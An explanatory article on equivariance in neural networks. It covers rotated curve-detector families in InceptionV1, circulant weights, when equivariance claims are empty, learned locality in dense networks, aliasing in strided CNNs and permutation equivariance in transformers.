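# Equivariance in neural network features: how networks learn symmetries that were not built in

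## What it means for a feature to be equivariant

A function is equivariant to a set of transformations, such as rotations of an image, if transforming its input changes its output by a fixed, matching transformation. The idea belongs to group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies symmetry. In machine learning, engineers mostly use it as a design principle, building networks whose structure guarantees equivariance. Researchers have also found it in ordinary trained networks whose design doesn't require it. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described image classifiers that contain many rotated, scaled, mirrored and recoloured versions of the same detector. They reported at least some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images.

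### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another list, whose entries are called neurons, or units, and whose values are the layer's activations. In the simplest image classifiers, a neuron multiplies each activation of the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A convolutional network computes the same weighted sum at every position of the image. In such a network, "neuron" means a channel, which is one detector together with its whole grid of activations.

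A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a vertical edge in one part of the image. The network may represent it with a single neuron or with a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) defines features as directions in general and treats single neurons as the convenient case. It defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. As a comment in the forum thread *What is a circuit?* notes, the early literature used "feature" for both the property of the input and the network's internal representation of it. Equivariance concerns the internal representation, because the activations change when the image does.

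A toy example will serve for everything that follows. Four neurons look at a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. One computes how much brighter the right column is than the left, and ReLU sets the result to zero if the left is brighter. The other three do the same for the top, the left and the bottom. They are edge detectors 90 degrees apart. Take a patch with brightness 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The right column exceeds the left by 3 and the top row exceeds the bottom by 1, so the activations are (3, 1, 0, 0). Now turn the patch anticlockwise, a quarter turn at a time:

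| Patch | Right | Top | Left | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One quarter turn | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two quarter turns | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Three quarter turns | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each turn of the patch moves every activation one place along, and the last one wraps around to the front. The first row therefore determines the other three.

### Groups, actions and the formula

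The quarter turns form a group. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) describes a symmetry group as a set of transformations where doing one after another gives a transformation in the set, and each has an inverse in the set that undoes it. Two quarter turns make a half turn, three quarter turns undo a single quarter turn, and the turn by zero degrees changes nothing. Mathematicians write this group of four rotations as $C_4$ or $Z_4$.

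A group action is a rule for how each member of a group changes some kind of object. It must meet two conditions, which *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (2025) calls identity and compatibility. The group's identity element must leave every object unchanged, and acting with $h$ and then with $g$ must give the same result as acting once with their combination $gh$. The same group can act on different objects in different ways. A quarter turn acts on a patch by moving its pixels, and on a list of four activations by the cyclic shift in the table. Four shifts restore the original list, just as four quarter turns restore the patch.

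With both actions in place the definition is one line. A function $f$ is equivariant if, for every transformation $g$ in the group and every input $x$,

$$f(g\,x) = g\,f(x).$$

The left side applies $g$ to the image before the network processes it, and the right side applies $g$ to the resulting activations. Both actions are written $g$ here, but they are usually different operations, so Cohen and Welling give them different symbols. In the toy example, the left side means turning the patch and then computing the four edges, while the right side means computing the four edges and then shifting the list. The table shows that both give the same result.

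Invariance is the special case in which the action on the output does nothing, so that $f(g\,x) = f(x)$. The sum of the four activations is 4 in every row, so it is invariant. It shows that the patch contains edges but not which way they face. That loss matters further up the network because, as Cohen and Welling note, invariant features cannot reveal whether the parts of an object are in the right spatial arrangement. One output can have some components that are invariant and others that change with the transformation. *Equivariant neural networks and equivarification* (2019) gives the example of a network that outputs which digit an image shows and at what angle. A quarter turn of the image should leave the digit unchanged and add 90 degrees to the angle.

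The toy example involves a single patch. Rotating a whole photograph also moves each patch, so in a convolutional network the action on a layer both rotates each neuron's grid of activations and permutes the grids among the neurons. Cohen and Welling derive this for ordinary convolutional networks. If such a network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of grids is equivariant even though no single grid is.

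### The ten curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best-known natural example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its early layers, mixed3b, contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines, each preferring a different orientation. Olah and colleagues apply the formula to these neurons using the group $Z_{10}$, the rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. The function $f$ takes an image and a position in it and returns the ten neurons' activations at that position, $(\mathrm{curve}_1(x), \ldots, \mathrm{curve}_{10}(x))$, instead of the four numbers in the toy example. As in that example, a member of the group acts on the image by rotating it, here around the chosen position, and on the list of activations by reordering it so that each neuron's preferred orientation turns by the same amount.

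They add that the formula holds "at least approximately". The qualification is needed partly because rotating an image on a pixel grid is not always exact. A 90-degree turn is exact, but a 36-degree turn lands between pixels and requires some interpolation. The neurons' preferred orientations are also unevenly spaced. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that each neuron's response peaks at its preferred angle and falls off on either side, and that the ten together span the full range of orientations, but with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations at once, partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported additional curve features whose preferred orientations fall between those of the neurons. For a trained network, then, the two sides of the formula are only nearly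 equal, and researchers have to decide how large a difference to accept.

Even a perfect set of ten features would satisfy the formula only for rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. After a rotation of 18 degrees, the curve lies halfway between the orientations preferred by two neighbouring features, so no reordering of the list describes the change.

### Copies, linear rules and symmetric weights

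People who call a network equivariant may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

One claim is that the neurons in a set are copies of each other, in that each computes what another computes on a transformed input. If $g$ is a quarter turn and $f_0$ is the right-edge detector, then detector number $k$ is $f_k(x) = f_0(g^{-k}x)$, which applies the original detector after turning the image back by $k$ quarter turns. The cyclic shift follows, since $f_k(g\,x) = f_0(g^{-k}g\,x) = f_{k-1}(x)$. Such a set is called a feature family, and the action on it only permutes neurons.

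A weaker claim is that the activations transform by some simple linear rule, whether or not any neuron is a copy of another. Suppose two neurons without ReLU measure horizontal and vertical contrast, so that an edge of strength $r$ facing in direction $\theta$ produces the pair $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$. Turning the image by any angle $\alpha$ replaces $\theta$ with $\theta + \alpha$, and by the usual trigonometric identities the new pair is the old one rotated by $\alpha$:

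$$(h,\ v) \;\mapsto\; (h\cos\alpha - v\sin\alpha,\ \ h\sin\alpha + v\cos\alpha).$$

The rule covers turns of 18 degrees as well as 90. The two neurons are quarter-turn copies of each other, but the pair contains no copy of either neuron turned by 36 degrees, or even by 180. Equivariant features can look even less like rotated copies. The four activations of the toy example can be rewritten as their sum, right minus left, top minus bottom, and the horizontal pair minus the vertical pair. The original patch then gives (4, 3, 1, 2), and a quarter turn changes this to (4, −1, 3, −2). The first number is invariant, the middle two rotate as a pair, and the last changes sign. These four numbers carry the same information as the original four and follow an equally exact rule, but someone who searched the neurons for four rotated versions of one detector would not find them.

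Copies are still common because ReLU restricts which linear rules can pass through it. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, use a known lemma about this restriction. If applying an invertible matrix before ReLU is always equivalent to applying some invertible matrix after it, then both matrices are the same permutation of the neurons, up to positive rescaling. The rotating pair does not meet this condition. A quarter turn takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which ReLU changes to (0, 3), whereas applying ReLU first and rotating second gives (−1, 3). Splitting each contrast into a positive and a negative part fixes this and gives the four edge detectors.

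The lemma restricts how a linear symmetry can act on whole layers on either side of ReLU, but directions read off a layer can still form rotating pairs. For example, summing the activations of ten ideal curve detectors, weighted once by the cosine of each detector's preferred orientation and once by the sine, gives two values that rotate as a pair whenever the activations shift along the family. The same layer can therefore contain both neurons that are copies of one another and pairs of directions that rotate, and failing to find copies among single neurons does not show whether a linear rule exists.

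The remaining claim is about circuits rather than features. Olah and colleagues write it as

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

where $W_{a \to b}$ is the weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ in the next layer, and $T$ is the transformation that carries each neuron to its counterpart. Neurons that stand in the same relation have the same weight between them. Suppose a second layer has four detectors of longer edges, each receiving weight 2 from the short-edge detector of its own orientation, −1 from the opposite one and 0 from the two at right angles:

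| To ↓ / From → | Right | Top | Left | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long right | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Long top | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Long left | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Long bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each row of the weight matrix is the previous row shifted one place, with wrap-around, which makes the matrix circulant. In a convolutional network, each entry is a small grid of weights, and the grid has to rotate as well. Shifting the inputs of a circulant matrix shifts its outputs, and applying ReLU before or after the shift gives the same result. So if the short-edge detectors are equivariant and the long-edge detectors share one bias (the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum), the long-edge detectors are equivariant on every input.

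A network can behave symmetrically without having symmetric weights. For example, the weights leaving a neuron that never fires can take any value without changing any activation. Bökman and Kahl describe a more realistic case. If every image in a dataset shows some important feature in several orientations at once, a network can detect it in only one orientation and still give the right, invariant answer on all those images, without containing a family of detectors. Symmetric output is therefore weak evidence of symmetric features, and symmetric features are incomplete evidence of symmetric weights, so testing whether real weights are symmetric requires examining the weights themselves.

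### When a claim of equivariance is empty

The formula does not specify the action on the outputs, and for a very large class of functions some action always satisfies it. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) show this in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. If $f$ never sends two different images to the same activations, we can recover each image from its activations. We can then define the action on activations as recovering the image, applying $g$, and applying $f$ again, which gives $M_g = f \circ g \circ f^{-1}$. With this definition, the formula holds by construction for any group of transformations. $M_g$ is a valid group action because $f^{-1} \circ f$ cancels in $M_g M_h$, leaving $M_{gh}$.

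A feature can be exactly equivariant without having learned anything about rotation. Suppose we randomly assign the numbers 1 to 16 to the sixteen possible black-and-white patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Rotating a patch might change its number from 7 to 12. A table of all such changes makes the numbering exactly equivariant, but the table needs an entry for every patch, and the entries for one patch and its rotations don't help predict the others.

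The objection does not apply to every function. As Cohen and Welling point out, if $f$ merges two images, so that $f(x) = f(y)$, then equivariance requires that it also merge their rotated versions. An action on the outputs that makes $f$ equivariant exists exactly when this holds for every such pair. A single edge detector fails this condition, because two patches can have the same excess of brightness on the right but differ in how much brighter the bottom is than the top. After an anticlockwise quarter turn, the bottom becomes the right, and the detector gives different outputs for the two patches. No action on its outputs can make the single detector equivariant, so equivariance is a property of the set of four detectors.

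*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) tests this minimum condition by checking whether the activations for the original images and for the rotated images determine one another exactly. Schlesinger and colleagues ran all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through a standard filter for vertical edges. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how much information the coarsened outputs before and after rotation carry about each other. A half turn scored 1, since it only flips the sign of the filter's output, while a quarter turn scored 0.195. The test is attractive because it needs no advance knowledge of the sign flip, but it also accepts arbitrary mappings. When they took a filter that treats all four directions alike and relabelled its outputs arbitrarily, the score stayed at 1, whereas a second measure, which compares the geometry of the activations,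 fell towards its chance level. They count this as a failure of the geometric measure, which is correct under the minimum definition. But the geometric measure was arguably better here for judging whether a network has learned a symmetry in a form that its later layers can use.

How much a claim of equivariance tells us therefore depends on how simple the action is. Lenc and Vedaldi ask that $M_g$ be simple, for example linear, and the same for every image, because the classifier or next layer that reads the activations mostly applies linear operations. Even linear maps differ in simplicity. A cyclic shift has no adjustable parameters once the order of the neurons is fixed, while a general matrix acting on a thousand activations has a million. When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps of about that size by plain least squares, the maps overfitted badly. A good fit by a large matrix is therefore little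 evidence of equivariance unless it also holds on images not used in the fitting.

Linearity is not a perfect dividing line either. Some networks compute squares of weighted sums, and Schlesinger and colleagues show that even when the underlying activations merely permute, their squares can involve products of different activations, which no matrix acting on the squares alone can supply. The rule that relates the outputs is then regular but not linear. Readers can judge whether an action is too complicated for the claim to be interesting only if the claim specifies the action.

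### The looser usage in interpretability

In interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, "equivariance" is often used more broadly than the formula allows. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their families have "holes" where a transformed neuron is missing. In others, the transformations have a weaker structure than a group or correspond to no simple operation on the image, as with dog-head detectors for short and long snouts, or matching detectors for humans and dogs. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, uses the term more broadly still. Its single entry for "Equivariance / Neuron families" covers any distinct but analogous neurons or features where one expects what is learned about one to carry over to the others, including neurons that respond to the same word in different languages.

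Under the strict definition, a hole in a family of detectors breaks equivariance entirely. Suppose the bottom-edge detector is removed from the toy example. A patch whose only edge faces downwards now produces (0, 0, 0), the same output as a blank patch. After an anticlockwise quarter turn, the edge faces right and the first patch produces, for example, (2, 0, 0), while the blank one still produces (0, 0, 0). The three remaining neurons give the same output for two inputs but different outputs for their rotated versions, so they are not equivariant under any action, even though they are still rotated copies of one detector. The snout detectors fail the definition for a different reason. Lengthening a snout twice produces a dog for which the family has no detector, and the transformation has no meaning for a photograph of a teapot, so there is no group and no action on the inputs to put into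 the formula.

The loose usage reduces the work of understanding a network. Olah and colleagues compare a family to a function that a compiler has copied into many places in a program. Someone who recognises the copies needs to understand the function only once. This is true even if the family is incomplete or the transformations do not form a group, so insisting on the formula would rule out families that help explain how a network works.

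The looser definition, "distinct but analogous", makes a claim of equivariance hard to disprove. Under the strict definition, one can compute $f(g\,x)$ and $g\,f(x)$ and report the difference as the error, including for images and angles that nobody looked at when proposing the family. The looser definition provides no such number, and a patient enough observer will find analogies in any list of several hundred neurons. Expecting that an understanding of one member carries over to the others can also hide exceptions, because, as Olah and colleagues warn, one member may be wired slightly differently.

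Part of the precision of equivariance can be recovered without a group. If someone edits a photograph to lengthen a dog's snout, the long-snout neuron should respond to the edited picture about as strongly as the short-snout neuron did to the original. This prediction can be tested on one pair of neurons at a time, even if other members of the family are missing. A set of neurons that passes such tests can fairly be called a "feature family", but "equivariance" is better reserved for cases where the group action can be written down.

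## Separating what the architecture supplies from what training adds: translation in MLPs and CNNs

Equivariance, $f(g\,x) = g\,f(x)$, is built in when a network's architecture ties the weights together so that the formula holds for every setting of the weights, including the random ones at the start of training. It is learned when it appears through training in an architecture that also allows non-equivariant networks. Translation, which shifts an image sideways or up and down, is a good symmetry for telling the two apart because CNNs nearly guarantee equivariance to it, while MLPs make no provision for it.

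A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has no built-in provision for translation. In its dense, or fully connected, layers, each neuron has a separate weight for every activation in the previous layer. A convolutional network (CNN) computes each value from only a small window of the previous layer (locality) and uses the same weights at every position (weight sharing).

### Which weights respect a shift

Take a row of six pixels and a dense layer that computes six weighted sums, $y = Wx$. Let $S$ be the matrix that moves every pixel one place to the right and the last pixel to the front, so that $(Sx)_i = x_{i-1}$, where $x_0$ means $x_6$. The outputs shift along with the pixels if $WSx = SWx$ for every $x$, which means $WS = SW$. Multiplying by $S$ on the right moves the columns of $W$ one place to the left, and multiplying by $S$ on the left moves its rows one place down:

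$$(WS)_{i,j} = W_{i,\,j+1}, \qquad (SW)_{i,j} = W_{i-1,\,j}.$$

The two products are therefore equal exactly when $W_{i,\,j+1} = W_{i-1,\,j}$ for all $i$ and $j$. Writing $i+1$ in place of $i$ gives

$$W_{i+1,\,j+1} = W_{i,\,j}.$$

Moving one step down and one step right in $W$, with wrap-around, always leads to the same weight. $W$ is therefore circulant, like the weights between the short-edge and long-edge detectors, and only circulant matrices commute with a one-step shift. A matrix that commutes with one shift also commutes with repeated shifts, so $W$ commutes with all six. As with the edge detectors, ReLU and a shared bias preserve equivariance.

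A convolution with a window of three pixels is a circulant matrix that is mostly zeros. With weight $a$ for the left neighbour, $b$ for the pixel itself and $c$ for the right neighbour, it is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} b & c & 0 & 0 & 0 & a \\ a & b & c & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & a & b & c & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & a & b & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & a & b & c \\ c & 0 & 0 & 0 & a & b \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dense layer has 36 free weights. A circulant one has 6, because its first row fixes the others, and the convolution has 3. The same count for a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels, with one output per pixel and windows of 3 by 3, shows how quickly the difference grows:

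| Layer | Six pixels | 32 by 32 image |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 36 | 1,048,576 |
| Dense with shared weights (circulant) | 6 | 1,024 |
| Local without shared weights | 18 | 9,216 |
| Local with shared weights (convolution) | 3 | 9 |

A convolutional layer is equivariant to translation only because it uses the same weights at every position. A locally connected layer also has small windows, but its weights differ between positions, so it can break the symmetry just as a dense layer can.

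A CNN is translation-equivariant even with random weights, so we learn nothing about training by shifting an image and watching the activations shift. Convolution applies the same filter at every position but does not apply rotated copies of it, so the ten rotated curve detectors in InceptionV1 must come from training. Built-in translation equivariance also makes such families practical to study. Olah and colleagues point out that a CNN needs one neuron for a feature, while a biological visual system has tens of thousands of translated copies.

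An MLP has to learn each copy of a filter separately. To match a single 3 by 3 filter on the larger image, training must produce 1,024 neurons, each with the same nine weights around a different pixel and zeros for the other 1,015. The neurons of a dense layer have no natural order, so the condition becomes $WS = PW$ for some permutation $P$, and the circulant pattern appears only after someone sorts the neurons by position.

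### Whether dense networks learn the copies

Olah and colleagues state that the first layer of a dense network trained on a visual task learns Gabor filters (small striped patches that respond to edges and lines) repeatedly at different positions, orientations and scales. They give this as background and show no measurements. There is a theoretical reason to expect dense networks to have difficulty learning this pattern, and other researchers report that ordinary training on photographs does not produce the full pattern.

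*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives the theoretical reason. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, has a symmetry when it starts a dense network from Gaussian random weights. Applying the same orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection in the space of all pixel values, to every training and test image leaves the probabilities of the network's predictions unchanged. Shuffling the pixels in a fixed way is one such transformation, so the training procedure has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

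In their simplest example, each image has $d$ pixels, exactly one of which is lit, with value +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. After $d/2$ training examples, at least half of the pixels have never been lit. An image that lights one of these has inner product zero with every training image, whether the value is +1 or −1. Because the training procedure is symmetric, the predictions depend only on these inner products, so the network treats the two cases alike and is wrong half the time on such images. A convolution that multiplies every pixel by one shared weight and adds up the results classifies every image correctly after a single training example.

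For a harder task, deciding whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half, Li and colleagues prove that a dense network needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs, while a constant number is enough for a CNN. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so $d^2$ is about nine million, though the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. The result concerns particular tasks, and it shows how many examples a dense network needs to learn the structure, not that it cannot learn it. Their symmetry argument implies that if plain SGD produces local filters, something in the data must have singled out individual pixels. If nothing in the data does, local filters can only come from a different training rule.

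Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, changed the training rule. He first measured what there was to gain on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. He built a deep and a shallow CNN, removed weight sharing from each to get a locally connected version, and then removed locality as well. After 4,000 passes through the data, the test accuracies were:

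| Version | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.79% | 87.05% |
| Locally connected | 86.07% | 85.86% |
| Dense | 63.62% | 78.63% |

Removing weight sharing reduced performance by 3.7 and 1.2 percentage points, and removing locality reduced it by a further 22.5 and 7.2. Most of the benefit of convolution here therefore came from locality, which is unrelated to equivariance. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that the regularising effect it analyses in convolutional networks needs only sparse connections, not shared weights.

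Neyshabur then trained the shallow dense network with β-LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of every weight and, after each step, sets weights below a threshold to zero. Accuracy rose from 78.63% to 85.19%, and the filters became local but sparse, skipping adjacent pixels. The penalty treats each pixel's weight separately, so it breaks the orthogonal symmetry of plain SGD. The method would perform equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, so the network must have learned from the images which pixels are neighbours. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) reports that repeatedly training a dense network and deleting its smallest weights also produces local filters, without an explicit penalty.

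This is learned locality but not learned equivariance, because nothing in β-LASSO pushes neurons centred on different pixels towards the same weights. Neyshabur left weight sharing for future work, reasoning that a description of the network has to specify which weights are equal as well as their values. Encouraging weights to be similar therefore shortens the description only if the pattern of sharing is simple.

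### The data that produce local, repeated filters

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, kept plain SGD and changed the data. They generated artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels by drawing smooth Gaussian noise with the same statistics at every position, then passing each pixel through a function that pushes it towards one of two extreme values. This creates sharp edges. A dense network with 100 hidden neurons had to tell images with fine patterns from images with coarse ones, and it was right more than 98% of the time. To measure how local a neuron's $D$ weights are, they used the inverse participation ratio,

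$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2},$$

which is 1 if a single weight is nonzero and $1/D$ if all are equally large. About half the neurons developed a high ratio, with weights concentrated in one small region. The others became wave patterns that covered the whole image.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance (the same correlations between every pair of pixels). These images are equally translation-invariant, and accuracy was only slightly lower, but every neuron learned a wave-shaped filter and no local filters appeared. Translation-invariant data are therefore not enough to produce local filters, even when the network can solve the task.

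Li and colleagues' argument may explain why. The mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution determine it completely. If the covariance is the same at every position, writing each image as a sum of waves and sliding each wave by a different amount leaves the distribution unchanged. Sliding the waves separately is an orthogonal transformation, so plain SGD must be just as likely to produce a given filter as any version of it with the waves slid apart. A filter confined to a compact spot needs its waves to line up, so nearly all the slid versions spread across the image. Sharp edges in the images remove this equal likelihood because an edge also needs its waves to line up, so sliding them separately changes the distribution.

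Ingrosso and Goldt also looked for weight sharing. The centres of the local filters were spread across the image, and on one-dimensional inputs with 100 pixels, the filters of a network with 301 neurons covered the whole row. After centring, these filters looked much like those of a CNN trained on the same task. This is the strongest evidence so far that an MLP can learn a family of translated filters, but the runs used 100,000 examples per pixel, or ten million for the one-dimensional images. The measure used to group the filters also compares only the strengths of their waves and ignores the waves' positions. It therefore matches a filter with its mirror image, which makes it a looser test than comparing the weights after a shift.

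In a follow-up, *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) derived an equation for the early training of a single ReLU neuron on data of this kind. One term limits the overall size of the weights. The other amplifies them, and how strongly it favours large weights over small ones depends on the excess kurtosis of individual pixel values. Excess kurtosis compares the tails of a distribution with those of a Gaussian, and reaches its minimum of −2 for pixels that take only two opposite values. If excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, a region whose weights are slightly larger than the rest grows faster and ends up as a local filter. If it is sufficiently positive, the neuron's weights form a wave.

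Their simulations agreed across 30 random starting points, and in 26 of 28 further runs the equation predicted the exact pixel where the filter would centre. They also proved that non-Gaussian data can fail to produce localised filters. Elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, yield waves even when their tails are extremely heavy. The argument about sliding waves also applies here, because the sliding leaves these distributions unchanged.

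It is unclear how much of this carries over to photographs. The filters in these models are spots with no preferred orientation, as Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge, so the models do not account for the Gabor filters that Olah and colleagues describe. Ingrosso and Goldt say that dense networks do not develop convolutional structure on their own in supervised image classification. Neyshabur's dense network trained by plain SGD gave an intermediate result, with filters that spanned the image but had similar weights at nearby pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt's position may be compatible with that of Olah and colleagues if the latter mean a loose collection of similar patterns at various places, without a copy at every position. To test the stricter claim that there is a copy at every position, someone would have to sort the filters of an MLP trained on photographs, shift them onto one another and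 report the differences.

### What sharing is worth once filters are local

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, separate the effects of locality and weight sharing in a model they can solve exactly. A convolutional "teacher" network labels random Gaussian inputs with $P$ positions. Two "student" networks with identical windows, one with shared weights and one without, learn to reproduce the labels. If the positions are uncorrelated, the student without sharing follows the same learning curve but takes exactly $P$ times as many steps, because each example corrects the shared filter at all $P$ positions but corrects each separate filter only at its own.

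The slower student does eventually learn a translation symmetry from Gaussian data, even though its architecture did not impose it. This doesn't contradict the control experiment of Ingrosso and Goldt, because here the wiring already determines which inputs are neighbours and a convolutional network generates the labels.

The factor of $P$ disappears when positions are correlated, as they are in photographs. With a correlation of 0.5 between positions, the student without sharing learned faster at the same learning rate (the size of each training step). When Mori and Weber chose the best learning rate for each student and each length of training, the student without sharing did better in short runs and the convolutional one did better in long runs. This makes the small benefit of sharing in Neyshabur's experiments less surprising, though his results do not fit the model neatly. Between 400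 and 4,000 passes through the data, the advantage of sharing shrank from 2.6 to 1.2 points in the shallow network and grew from 2.7 to 3.7 in the deep one.

### Where a CNN's guarantee stops

The derivation assumed that pixels leaving one side of the image re-enter on the other. Real images do not wrap around, and most CNNs pad the border with zeros in place of the missing neighbours. In the six-pixel matrix, this deletes the $a$ in the top right corner and the $c$ in the bottom left, so $W$ is no longer circulant. Consider the filter with $a = 1$ and $b = c = 0$, which copies each pixel one place to the right. A bright pixel in any of the first five places produces a response, but one in the sixth produces none, because its copy would land outside the image. The maximum response over all positions therefore depends on whether the bright pixel was at the edge. *On Translation Invariance in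 CNNs* (2020) reports that a single convolutional layer followed by such a maximum learned to tell perfectly whether a patch lay at the top left or the bottom right of an image. Training can thus remove a symmetry that the architecture seemed to supply. In deep networks, border effects can reach far inwards because later neurons depend on large parts of the image.

Stride causes a second failure. To save computation, most CNNs keep only some of the positions between layers. A stride of 2 keeps every second one. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max-pooling, which replaces each small window with its largest value. The input is the row

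$$[0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1].$$

Max pooling over windows of two pixels with stride 2 turns the input $[0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1]$ into $[0, 1, 0, 1]$. If the input is shifted one place to the left, to $[0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0]$, the output is $[1, 1, 1, 1]$. No shift turns one output into the other. Their sums also differ, at 2 and 4, so averaging over all positions in a later layer would not produce invariance. Shifting the input by two places causes no problem, because the output becomes $[1, 0, 1, 0]$, which is the original output shifted by one.

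Zhang splits the operation in two to find the fault. Taking the maximum at every position, without skipping any, gives $[0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1]$, and this step is equivariant. Keeping every second value then selects either the even or the odd places, depending on the shift. The row varies too quickly for such coarse sampling, which is the problem that signal engineers call aliasing. The standard remedy is to blur before discarding anything. Averaging each value with its two neighbours, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and then keeping every second value gives

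$$[0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 1] \quad\text{and}\quad [0.75,\ 0.75,\ 0.75,\ 0.75]$$

for the two versions of the input. The outputs are closer than before, and both now add up to 3. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, blurring made the predicted class agree between two shifted versions of an image up to 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy rose as well, by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Strides multiply with depth, so a network with five stride-2 layers is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the accumulated factor for one classifier, InceptionResNetV2, at 60, which means exact equivariance is guaranteed for only one in 3,600 translations. They also found that shifting small images on a black background by one pixel changed the top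 prediction of one version of ResNet-50 in 29% of cases. With ordinary crops, which are more like the training images, the prediction changed in 14% of cases. The often-quoted rate of about 30% therefore applies to an unusual kind of image, but the lower rate is still far from invariance.

Later designs restore more of the lost symmetry. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduces a way to choose which positions to keep so that the final output is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by whole pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) notes that this method does not guarantee equivariant activations inside the network. Its design also modifies the nonlinear functions, which create new fine detail after every blur, and extends invariance to shifts by fractions of a pixel.

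In a standard CNN, training may account for part of any observed insensitivity to shifts. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) cites an earlier experiment by Kauderer-Abrams in which augmented training data, such as shifted copies, affected translation invariance more than the number of pooling layers or the size of the filters did. Azulay and Weiss add that invariance learned this way holds only for images similar to those in the training set.

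### What a transformer builds in

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, divides its input into pieces called tokens and represents each as a list of numbers. Most of its computation applies the same weights to each token separately. The exception is attention, which replaces each token's list with a weighted average over all tokens. Stack the lists as the rows of a matrix $X$. Simplified to its essentials, attention computes

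$$F(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(X M X^{\top}\right) X V,$$

where $M$ and $V$ are learned matrices and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Now reorder the tokens with a permutation matrix $P$. The scores become $P X M X^{\top} P^{\top}$, so their rows and columns are reordered in the same way, and softmax leaves this reordering intact. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity,

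$$F(PX) = P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(X M X^{\top}\right) P^{\top} P X V = P\,F(X).$$

Attention is therefore equivariant to every permutation of the tokens, whatever the weights. These permutations include cyclic shifts, but this is too much symmetry for most purposes, because scrambling a sentence would only scramble the order of the outputs. Designers break the symmetry by adding a position encoding to each token, a list of numbers that depends on the token's position. If every position has its own learned encoding, the architecture no longer guarantees translation equivariance, and training has to restore whatever the task needs. If the encoding enters attention only through the distance between two tokens, attention remains equivariant to translation by whole tokens, apart from effects at the ends of the sequence. Most language models also let each token attend only to earlier ones, which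 rules out permutation equivariance even without position encodings.

Image transformers also lose translation equivariance at an earlier stage, when they cut the picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and use each patch as a token. Applying the same layer to every patch is equivalent to a convolution with stride 16, so a shift by 16 pixels just moves the contents of each patch into the next one. A smaller shift changes what every patch contains, and because the layer is dense within each patch, it has to learn these shifts as an MLP would. We can only tell by measurement whether a trained vision transformer or a trained CNN is closer to exact equivariance.

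### A checklist for claims that a symmetry was learned

1. Write down the group and its action on the inputs and on the activations, including what happens at the borders and whether shifts cover whole pixels or fractions.
2. Run the test on the same architecture with several sets of random weights. If the symmetry is already exact, it is built in. If it is approximate, the trained network has to beat that baseline.
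3. Multiply the strides, and the patch size if there is one, up to the layer in question. Test shifts that are not multiples of the result, because the architecture may already account for the others.
4. Repeat the test with wrap-around borders, or with the object well inside the frame, to separate padding from other causes.
5. In a dense layer, sort the neurons before judging the weights. A family of copies in random order looks like no family at all.
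6. Retrain with the suspected cause removed, for example without augmentation or on Gaussian data with the same covariance. If the symmetry remains, the cause lies elsewhere.
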